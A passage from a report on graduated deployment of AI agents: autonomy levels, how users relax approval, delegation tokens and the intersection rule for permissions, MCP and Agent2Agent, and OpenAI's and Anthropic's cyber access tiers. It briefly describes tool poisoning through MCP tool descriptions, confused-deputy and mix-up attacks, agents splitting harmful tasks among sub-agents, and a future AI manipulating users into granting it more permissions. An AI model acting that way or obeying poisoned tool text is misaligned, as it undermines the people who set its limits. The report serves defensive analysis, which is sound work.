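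The last row has a less obvious problem, because Feng and colleagues let the user set the conditions for approval at level 4. The furniture maker could therefore require approval for every payment at first, later only for payments above £500, and finally only above the monthly limit. The agent would stay at level 4 while the amount it could spend without a clerk's approval rose from nothing to the whole monthly limit, so a gate that applies only when the level changes would not cover any of these increases.

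### How users widen an agent's permissions

People often widen an agent's permissions without any formal review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, a programming agent that at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Among people who joined after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

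Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions (a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

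These users are hard to place on the five-level scale. They approve nothing in advance, but they redirect the agent, which an observer at level 5 cannot do. Claude Code also asks them questions, most often about which approach to take. Level 3 is probably the best fit, which would put a programmer who lets the agent run for half an hour at a lower level than a clerk who approves every payment.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth even when new models came out. If autonomy simply followed capability, it should have jumped with each release, so this gives some support to Feng and colleagues' claim that the two are separate.

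Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result before using it. A finance department may widen agents' permissions more slowly, or have less opportunity to catch mistakes as it does so.

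Newer figures raise doubts about whether asking users for approval achieves much. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

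A 97% approval rate might only mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. To find out, Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. These caveats do less to explain why the refusal rate fell over a session.

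From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans used the classifier by default, unless users had chosen another setting. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave administrators time to review the change. A developer can thus change how much supervision thousands of agents receive without releasing a new model, so a deployer that watches only for new model versions could miss the change.

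### Does a level show how safe an agent is?

A level identifies who supervises an agent, but not how well that person does it. If the furniture maker's clerks caught only 13.6% of wrong payments, removing them would increase the number that go through by about 16%, but if they caught 95%, removing them would multiply that number by 20. Both changes could be classed as the same step from level 4 to level 5. The World Economic Forum suggests regularly testing supervisors with cases where the right answer is known, which would let a company estimate what share of errors they catch.

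The level number also doesn't show how much an agent can affect or whether anyone can undo its actions. An agent that files invoices and one that pays them could both be at level 5. A misplaced file takes a minute to fix, but the company may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, prefer to describe these features directly, in three parts. The deployment context is the task and the place where the system does it. Affordances are the system's resources and opportunities for affecting the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. For the payment agent, the connection to the bank is an affordance, and the £500 limit is a permission.

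Affordances and permissions raise different questions at a gate. For an affordance, Stix and colleagues would first ask whether the task needs it, then consider every action it could make possible. An agent that only drafts payments does not need a bank connection, even one with a limit of zero. For permissions, they recommend the minimum that the task requires. They also want companies to take into account that a future system could manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more affordances or permissions.

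Context can matter more than the level of autonomy. In one example from Stix and colleagues, the military uses one AI system to transcribe archival documents and another in active targeting. Both might work without approval, but an error in the second could kill people before anyone had time to respond. Stix and colleagues chose this approach partly because researchers disagree about which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, whereas a company can already limit a system's connections and permissions.

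The case for a short scale is that people will use it. A small supplier can check a number in a contract, but it is unlikely to read a seven-part profile for every customer's agent. A common scale also saves companies from translating between schemes. The US road safety regulator replaced its own levels for automated vehicles with SAE's in 2016. Detailed permissions also have practical problems. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of five commercial agents and 21 research papers and open-source systems, found that few of the research systems let users edit or revoke permissions they had already given. The commercial agents tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests.

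This argument supports a short description better than it supports a single number. Even SAE attaches operating conditions to its levels. The furniture maker could do the same in one line: "level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale; a human clerk approves every payment; £500 maximum; listed suppliers only; no contact with outside software". A supplier could read that in seconds, and most changes that matter would alter it. The company would still keep the full profile for its own gates and for incident investigators.

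Neither a number nor a profile determines what happens when two agents with different rules interact. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a buyer's agent and a vendor's agent with different spending limits or approval requirements, but does not propose a general way to resolve the conflict. Its rule for chains of agents is clearer. An agent may do only what both its own profile and that of the agent calling it allow. This works between companies only if each side's software can read and enforce the other's limits.

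## How can one organisation honour a permission that another has set?

An organisation can honour another's limit on an agent only if the limit arrives with the agent's request, in a form that software can check. The organisation also needs to know which agent is asking and on whose behalf. Existing web standards such as OAuth already do much of this. They work fairly well when one agent deals with one outside service, but much less well when that agent hands work to other agents.

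### One request, step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent that process a patient's claim together. If neither can check whom the other represents, a third agent could pose as the hospital and submit false claims, or the insurer could reject genuine ones for fear of fraud.

Suppose a hospital clerk wants the insurer to approve a knee scan for one patient. Under the scheme that South and colleagues propose, the request could go like this:

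1. The clerk logs in through an identity provider, a service that vouches for the hospital's staff. The provider issues a user token, which is a signed digital record of who the clerk is.
2. The clerk registers the agent with the same provider, or the agent's vendor does so automatically. The agent gets its own token with a unique identifier, which can also describe what the agent cannot do.
3. The clerk signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It lists what the agent may do for this patient and expires at 5 p.m. It also gives one web address where the insurer can check whether the clerk has revoked it, and another where the insurer can report what the agent did.
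4. The agent sends its request with the tokens. The insurer's software checks the signatures, the expiry time and the revocation address, then checks that the delegation covers this request.
5. The insurer records the request, the tokens and its decision, and the hospital keeps its own record.
6. If something goes wrong, the clerk revokes the delegation and the insurer refuses the agent's next request.

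The simpler alternative is to give the agent the clerk's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, calls this a common pattern. The insurer then sees only the clerk, so it cannot set a lower limit for the agent or find out later which of them made a request. South and colleagues describe a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal in this way. The portal gives it a video assessment, which the agent cannot process because it reads only text. The agent's diagnosis carries a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. A separate agent token could have prompted the portal to ask for a human review.

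A model's name is not enough to identify an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share the same model-weight fingerprint. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposes identifiers for individual instances, such as a single chat session, much as an aircraft's registration identifies one Boeing 747. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes using them to link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an identifier could also carry certifications.

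For a staged release, the most helpful details to include would be the model version and the gates the agent has passed. The insurer could then return the agent to a more limited stage if the hospital changed the model. But someone the insurer trusts has to vouch for these details. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents.

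The length of a grant matters because tokens leak. NIST notes that people often leave access keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief can use a ten-minute token for at most ten minutes, but a one-year key may work until somebody notices the theft. Short expiry times achieve little if the agent can renew its token automatically, so revoking the grant must also stop renewals. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession adds protection by requiring the sender to prove that it holds a secret key as well as the token. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens.

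### The intersection rule

The agent should be able to take an action only if the user, the deployer and the owner of the resource all allow it. If U, D and R are the sets of actions that each allows, then:

effective permission = U ∩ D ∩ R

In the example, the clerk is the user, the hospital is the deployer and the insurer owns the resource. The clerk can delegate only actions that she is allowed to take herself.

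| Action | Clerk allows it | Hospital allows it | Insurer allows it | Agent may do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the patient's cover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request approval for a scan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attach medical notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the patient's earlier claims | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Withdraw a request | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Appeal against a refusal | Yes | Yes | No | No |

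For amounts, the lowest limit applies. If the clerk allows scans costing up to £800, the hospital £2,000 and the insurer £500, the agent can request a scan costing up to £500. The earliest expiry time also applies. All conditions apply, so if the hospital requires the clerk's approval and the insurer requires a doctor's reference number, the agent needs both.

No organisation needs to see the whole table to apply it. The hospital can leave "withdraw a request" out of the token, and the insurer can apply its own limits when the request arrives. But a limit set only in the hospital's harness disappears when someone changes a setting. Putting the limit in the token lets the insurer enforce it as well.

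This rule suits graduated deployment because any party can roll the agent back alone, but all three must agree to each action before the agent can take it. However, if the insurer starts accepting automated appeals next spring, the agent in the table can file them immediately, because the clerk and the hospital have already permitted this. Nobody at the hospital would have decided that the agent was ready. The hospital should therefore grant only the actions it currently wants the agent to take, and the insurer should require new tokens when it starts allowing an action.

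The parties must also agree on what each action means. "Amend a request" might mean correcting a date at the hospital but include replacing a scan with an operation at the insurer, and both could allow it without noticing the difference. South and colleagues recommend starting with limits on resources, such as particular files and tools, because ordinary software can enforce them reliably, whereas tasks such as "get this scan approved" are harder to specify. They also suggest that a language model could translate a plain instruction into formal rules for the user to check. A clerk who checks fifty sets of rules a day will probably miss mistakes, so it would be better for specialists to write one set for scan requests that clerks can reuse.

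### When the agent delegates

Suppose the hospital's agent starts a sub-agent to collect documents. The parent holds P, the set of three permissions in the table. It offers the sub-agent a set G, containing "attach medical notes" and "read earlier claims". The sub-agent should receive P ∩ G, which contains only "attach medical notes", because the parent cannot grant access that it doesn't have. If the sub-agent starts another agent and offers it a set H, that agent receives P ∩ G ∩ H. No agent can therefore have more permissions than its parent. The World Economic Forum's rule for chains of agents works in the same way. Each agent's token must also expire no later than its parent's, and revoking the parent's token must cancel all those below it.

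Limits on totals need an extra rule. If the parent has £500 to spend and starts five sub-agents with £500 each, no sub-agent exceeds the parent's limit, but together they could request £2,500. The insurer would have to count every request against the clerk's original grant, so each token needs to identify that grant. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises the related concern that an agent could split a harmful task among sub-agents.

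An organisation can also gain access it was not given by sending a request to an agent with more permissions. The insurer's agent might be able to read every claim. If the hospital's agent requests another patient's file and the insurer's agent uses its own access to retrieve it, the hospital obtains a file it could not have opened directly. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. The insurer can prevent it by having ordinary software check the hospital's permissions before the insurer's agent opens the file, regardless of the model's assessment of the request.

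### What the protocols supply and leave out

OAuth supplies the basic pattern. For example, a traveller can use it to let an online calendar read an airline itinerary without sharing the airline password. The calendar gets a token that covers certain data. OpenID Connect adds verified information about the person who logged in. Together, OAuth and OpenID Connect cover much of the scan request.

They fit agents less well. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0 assumes a person is present to consent and that permission passes only one step, from one client to one service. Companies that apply OAuth unchanged to agents either let the agent reuse the person's token or give it a broad, permanent key. Extensions help with some of this. NIST describes Rich Authorization Requests, which allow more detailed permissions than OAuth's usual labels, and Transaction Tokens, a specification still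 in development that is meant to narrow permissions as agents pass them on.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. The insurer could run an MCP server with a tool for checking cover, and the hospital's agent would connect as a client. Model Context Protocol (2026), the specification's July revision, assigns the client and server their roles in OAuth and requires the server to check that a token was issued for that server. Without that check, another service that received a token from the hospital's agent might be able to use it at the insurer.

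MCP does not determine who should get a token, because its specification leaves out how the authorisation server, which issues tokens, works internally. Authorisation is also still optional, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. If an insurer says it supports MCP, the hospital knows that the two systems can connect, but not whether the insurer checks anyone's permissions.

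An extension to MCP now lets an organisation manage access centrally. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes how an administrator can approve a connection in Claude once and staff inherit access through their existing groups. The hospital can also withdraw access from one place. But unless the hospital keeps a separate step in which the clerk delegates the task, her column in the table will be a copy of the hospital's.

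Agent2Agent, which Google launched in 2025, is for conversations between agents. The insurer's agent publishes an "agent card" with its skills, its address and the login methods it accepts. The hospital's agent sends the insurer's agent a task and can answer questions along the way, such as a request for another document. Agent2Agent uses ordinary web login methods and leaves the insurer to decide what each caller may do. The insurer writes the card itself, so the card is not independent evidence that the agent is safe.

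Other standards manage an agent's identity before and after it makes a request. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) lists SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity, and SCIM, which can create, update and revoke identities across systems. SCIM could remove a hospital's retired agent from the insurer's records. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns that agents can keep their access if their owners do not shut them down properly.

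South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the hospital's agent could carry. The agent could show the insurer only the facts the insurer needs, and the insurer could check them without always relying on one central provider. The provider would then learn less about patients' dealings with insurers. But OpenID Connect has better-tested ways to renew and revoke access, so South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be most practical.

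The largest gap is in longer chains of delegation, where agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard let every service in such a chain trace the permission back to the person who gave it. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards, was at an early stage. For now, the hospital can avoid the problem by having its sub-agents return documents to the main agent and letting only that agent contact the insurer. This may be slower, but the insurer has only one delegation to check.

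### Who is writing the standards?

In February 2026, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support international standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for information on securing agents. Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents, starting with agents inside companies and leaving out external agents from untrusted sources. The hospital's agent falls between these two groups, because the insurer probably has a contract with the hospital but does not control its agent.

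The proposal drew more than 600 responses, which helped shape the ten principles NIST published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. An insurer can use the principles as a checklist, but NIST has not yet produced the practice guide, which will include worked examples from its laboratory.

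NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), to which CAISI (now CAISSI) contributed, sets out voluntary practices that include keeping evidence, shutting down undesired activity and coordinating with affected parties. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers. A hospital that followed them would tell the insurer if the hospital's agent had sent unauthorised requests.

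The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, looks after both agent protocols. Google gave it Agent2Agent in June 2025. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports that MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, joined the foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Under a new policy, MCP's maintainers must wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before they remove it. This gives hospitals and insurers time to adapt, but they may also keep using outdated methods for longer. For example, WorkOS reports that the July revision deprecated the older way for client software to register with an authorisation server. The policy keeps that method in the specification until at least July 2027.

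### Adoption and weaknesses

MCP has spread quickly. Anthropic reported in July that developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. Claude's directory listed over 950 servers, which Anthropic said millions of people used every day. Download counts include repeated automatic installations, so they are a poor guide to how many organisations use MCP, and they don't measure how many connections check permissions.

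Surveys of the servers themselves are less encouraging. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned 1,899 open-source servers and found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% and "tool poisoning", in which a tool's description contains misleading instructions for the agent, in 5.5%. The security company Astrix examined more than 5,000 servers the same year. About half relied on long-lived keys or similar secrets, and fewer than one in ten used OAuth. Both surveys predate the July 2026 revision, and many published servers may have few users, so these figures may not hold for the connections that hospitals and banks rely on.

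A better specification only helps if developers follow it. Since June 2025, clients following the MCP specification have had to name the server they want a token for, but WorkOS says developers still widely omit this step and the server's matching check. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that there is a gap between the detailed control people expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

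### Does a common protocol spread a common flaw?

One objection to common protocols is that a single flaw could affect everyone at once. Suppose 20 hospitals each connect to 10 insurers, making 200 connections. If each connection is built separately and has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the organisations should expect about 10 flawed connections, and rarely more than 20. If all 200 follow one protocol, the average is still 10, but there is a 5% chance that all 200 fail together. That could be much worse than 10 separate failures, because every hospital would have to go back to telephoning insurers on the same day.

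The 5% is probably too high for the common protocol, because many more people inspect it than would inspect a private connection between one hospital and one insurer, and they can fix it for everybody. The July revision of MCP added a defence against "mix-up" attacks, which trick client software about which authorisation server it is dealing with. McCaffrey says the change closes the entire class of attacks. That may be too optimistic, because according to the Agentic AI Foundation, clients must check the server's identity when the response includes it. A client connected to an older server that leaves it out may still be exposed. Each client also has to install the update before it is protected.

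Private connections are also harder to revoke. An insurer with ten kinds of private connection may need ten procedures to cut off a faulty agent, and staff may have forgotten one of them by the time an incident occurs. With common tokens and identifiers, the insurer could block the agent everywhere at once. This benefit seems large enough to favour common protocols, provided that organisations can install urgent fixes quickly and keep some way to work without the connection.

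A harder problem is that a common protocol makes integration easier, so organisations may connect systems they would otherwise have kept apart. If the hospitals and insurers had built only 40 private connections, each with a 5% chance of a flaw, they would expect two flawed ones. With 200 connections, the chance would have to fall to 1% to keep the expected number at two. An insurer can reduce the possible harm by letting each newly connected hospital only check patients' cover at first, and accepting requests for treatment after it has tested how quickly both sides can revoke access.

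## How do AI developers give different users different access?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can decide what each account gets. One customer may get the model with fewer filters than the public version has, another may get a different model, and a third may receive only a finished result, such as a software patch. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used these options to build formal access tiers for cyber security, where a defender testing a system and a criminal breaking into it often need the same help.

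### From GPT-2 to structured access

The best-known early staged release was based on model size and made little distinction between users. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for spam and false news. At first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It added versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared larger versions privately with a few research groups. In November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

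That doesn't show whether the delay prevented any. The delay became less effective in August, when two researchers from Brown University published a replication of the largest version, more than two months before OpenAI released it.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, summarise two later proposals. Solaiman described a gradient that runs from fully closed systems through staged release and hosted access to downloadable weights and full openness, with the developer giving up control as openness increases. Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which the developer offers a model's capabilities through an interface it controls. The developer can then enforce rules, monitor use, revoke access and treat two users of the same model differently.

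### Which defenders to favour

A developer that wants to help defenders more than attackers has to decide how many people to give access to and how closely to check them. If a tool only finds common coding errors, the developer can offer it to everyone and focus on discounts and training for defenders who would otherwise not use it. If a model can write working attacks, the developer might ask applicants to prove who they are and explain why they need it, then monitor what they do. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer might give access to only a handful of organisations after closely reviewing their security, or give access to nobody and run tests for those organisations itself.

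The best choice also depends on the defender. A browser maker can fix a flaw once for hundreds of millions of people, and it has staff who can keep a powerful account secure. A water company may have more to lose from an attack but no staff who could use the model, so it probably needs a finished product more than access. A lone researcher with no employer to vouch for them may find serious flaws in free software that nobody is paid to check. Developers who vetted applicants only on their organisation's security would admit the browser maker and turn away the other two.

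### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership scheme for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels in May:

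- Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards.
- Vetted defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works.
- A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for tasks such as penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The standard version refused to write an exploit for the flaw and offered safer help, such as a scanner to find affected systems. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to attack live websites and tested it on the local server.

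The last request named a website, but nothing in the exchange proved that its owner had agreed, so OpenAI was relying on its vetting of the customer. OpenAI accepted that broader access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting.

Vetted defenders still could not get help with stealing credentials, hiding inside a network, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. They also had to protect their accounts, since anyone who took over a vetted account would gain the same access. From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on phishing-resistant login, while organisations could attest that their own login was already phishing-resistant. From September, OpenAI required hardware security keys for every individual in the programme.

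OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reorganised the vetted levels in August as Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced testing. It also published figures that help to explain why OpenAI needed a separate model for the upper tier. A request can fail because a filter outside the model blocks it or because the model itself has learned to refuse. Blue removed the filters. On OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, this made almost no difference:

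| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test covers only the riskier work, so Blue may still have helped a lot with everyday defence. But the figures suggest that a mistake about who gets Blue would be much less serious than one about who gets Red. In May, OpenAI had trained its upper-tier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, mainly to refuse less, without making it much more capable. It trained the newer upper-tier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to be better at some attacks as well.

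By late November, a customer's access depended on the model as well as the tier. Blue still reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI said that Blue customers had the same safeguards as the public on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. In August, OpenAI had offered Red to approved individuals as well as organisations, but it had since limited Red to organisations, with a few exceptions. A researcher whose approval stayed the same all autumn could therefore fall further behind the most capable model with each release.

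GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, requires a further approval. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cyber security, the highest rating in its framework, and added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. These checks address the weakness in the May example, but OpenAI does not explain in its description how the software determines what a website's owner has agreed to. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that individual researchers can get the model only by invitation, after checks on their identity and professional suitability.

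### Anthropic's partners, then its tiers

Anthropic began by giving access to organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, some of them in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cyber security agency were also admitted.

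A week later, Anthropic began to offer the same model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing members could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). When a Fable user asks for certain risky help with cyber security or biology, the safeguards pass the request to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may still give a useful answer. Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be diverted too.

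This arrangement lets Anthropic widen access by adjusting its safeguards, without training another model. The disadvantage is that the public uses nearly the same system as vetted customers. Someone who bypassed Fable's safeguards might gain much of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos users, whereas someone who bypassed the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol would still face a model that refuses most advanced requests.

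In August, Anthropic turned to giving people a model's results without direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that security companies would run Mythos inside their own products. A customer might receive a list of suggested patches but couldn't ask for an exploit. Anthropic also let business customers scan their own code with Mythos, provided that a person approved each patch. This could suit the water company, which only needs the repairs, but it doesn't suit a professional tester, who has to try things that no product designer anticipated.

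In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program from a single level of access for vetted users to three tiers, and moved Glasswing members into the highest. The table compares the two developers' tiers in late 2026, using OpenAI's published rules and those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Who decides | What it is for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
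| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | OpenAI, after an identity or business check | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Reduced refusals on the newest models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | OpenAI, in a separate review | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber, unless OpenAI approves it separately |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Anthropic, after an identity or business check | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Penetration testing |
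| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Anthropic, using evidence of past testing | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Tests of critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Anthropic, with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Uses banned in every tier, such as extortion and physical damage |

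None of Anthropic's cyber tiers relaxes its safeguards for biology, so a bank's security team with Specialized Access faces the same limits as everyone else if it asks a risky question about viruses. Separating the two seems sensible, because a certificate in penetration testing doesn't show that someone can work safely with pathogens. A biology tier would need its own evidence, such as a laboratory's safety approvals. It would probably also need to be stricter, since a company can often patch a flaw that an attacker has learned about, but nobody can quickly protect people against a new virus.

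### Does one developer's approval count with another?

The two companies' tiers differ more than they appear to. A security team with Anthropic's lowest tier gets adjusted safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.2, while a team with OpenAI's lowest tier gets no adjusted safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. An insurer that offered lower premiums to companies with "basic defender access" would therefore be rewarding quite different kinds of access, depending on the developer.

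Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's application rules include a faster route for companies that the other has approved. Escape, a security company, joined both programmes in the same month but was admitted to each separately. Both developers use an outside company, Persona, for part of the checking. Persona verifies businesses for OpenAI, which then does its own review, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Persona also checks government ID and selfies for Anthropic. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud still need OpenAI's approval. Anthropic's approval of one company account doesn't extend to the company's other accounts.

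A six-person company that tests other businesses' security, for example, can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, has two testers with recognised certificates and can show recent work. But the tier covers only the company's own systems, so it must apply again before using the model for clients. OpenAI also excludes services for clients from Daybreak and sends such companies to a separate partner scheme. The company therefore needs three approvals, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, before it can use both developers' models in its ordinary business.

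These restrictions stop a vetted company from reselling its access to just anybody. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the company's own staff run the model and review what the client receives. Since the autumn, it has also accepted applications for defence products whose users cannot direct the model. It doesn't yet allow products that let users direct the model.

Full mutual recognition would save the six-person company a lot of paperwork, but the more careless developer would then set the standard for both. Developers could more safely share the facts behind an approval, such as a company's registration and its testers' certificates, and each make their own decision. The signed credentials that South and colleagues describe could carry these facts. Developers could also tell one another when they expel a customer for misuse. Otherwise, someone OpenAI removed for attacking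 a hospital could apply to Anthropic the next day with a clean record.

### Access for outside evaluators

Researchers who test models for developers may need to look inside the model or examine its training data, whereas defenders mostly want fewer refusals. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) call for common terms and access tiers for this testing. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops with evaluators, AI developers and security specialists. Google supported the project.

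They use three broad levels. An evaluator with "black-box" access can only send requests and read the replies. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access includes the weights, the training data and the documentation. Their main tool is a matrix that divides access more finely, into six types that range from sending requests to using the developer's computing infrastructure. For each type, it gives an indicative severity for seven risks:

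- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer trained it;
- tampering with the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
- stolen credentials;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

The matrix is useful because shallow access isn't always low-risk. Somebody who can only send requests may collect enough replies to train a partial copy of the model. Vetting the recipients doesn't remove the risk either. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, where anyone could download it without Meta's approval.

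With common tiers, an evaluator who received grey-box access from two developers could expect to see about the same things, and a reader could tell whether two safety reports were based on equally deep tests. The severity ratings are weaker evidence because, as Hurel and colleagues point out, some of the threats are theoretical and developers disclose few incidents. The matrix also leaves out open models and access for governments, so it would need more work before it could cover every outside test of a staged release.

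### Tiers for everyone

Toh and Jain go much further and propose that independent public bodies should classify all AI systems, including agents, and set who may use each class. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone could use it anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with stricter identity checks for more capable systems. Tier 3 is for frontier systems. Only vetted organisations could use these, and developers would not publish the weights. To support withholding the weights, they cite Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

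They rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. A system's tier is the highest it receives on any of the four. A model sold to schools would still be in Tier 3 if it could plan serious cyberattacks, so developers could not avoid the controls by calling a product educational.

The same rule produces odd results for agents, because Toh and Jain put any system offered for autonomous operation in at least Tier 3. The furniture maker's payment agent would fall into that tier once it paid suppliers unaided, even if it used a modest model and could spend only £2,000 a month. The company would then need the kind of vetting intended for frontier systems in defence and aviation. A limit on payments would deal with most of the agent's risk at far less cost. The proposal is more persuasive for highly capable models, whose danger depends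 mainly on who uses them.

Public classification would also address a conflict of interest, since developers currently both sell access and decide who deserves it. But a public body would need to keep up with developers' changes. OpenAI, for example, changed which models its Blue tier covered at least twice between August and November.

### Do the tiers favour large organisations?

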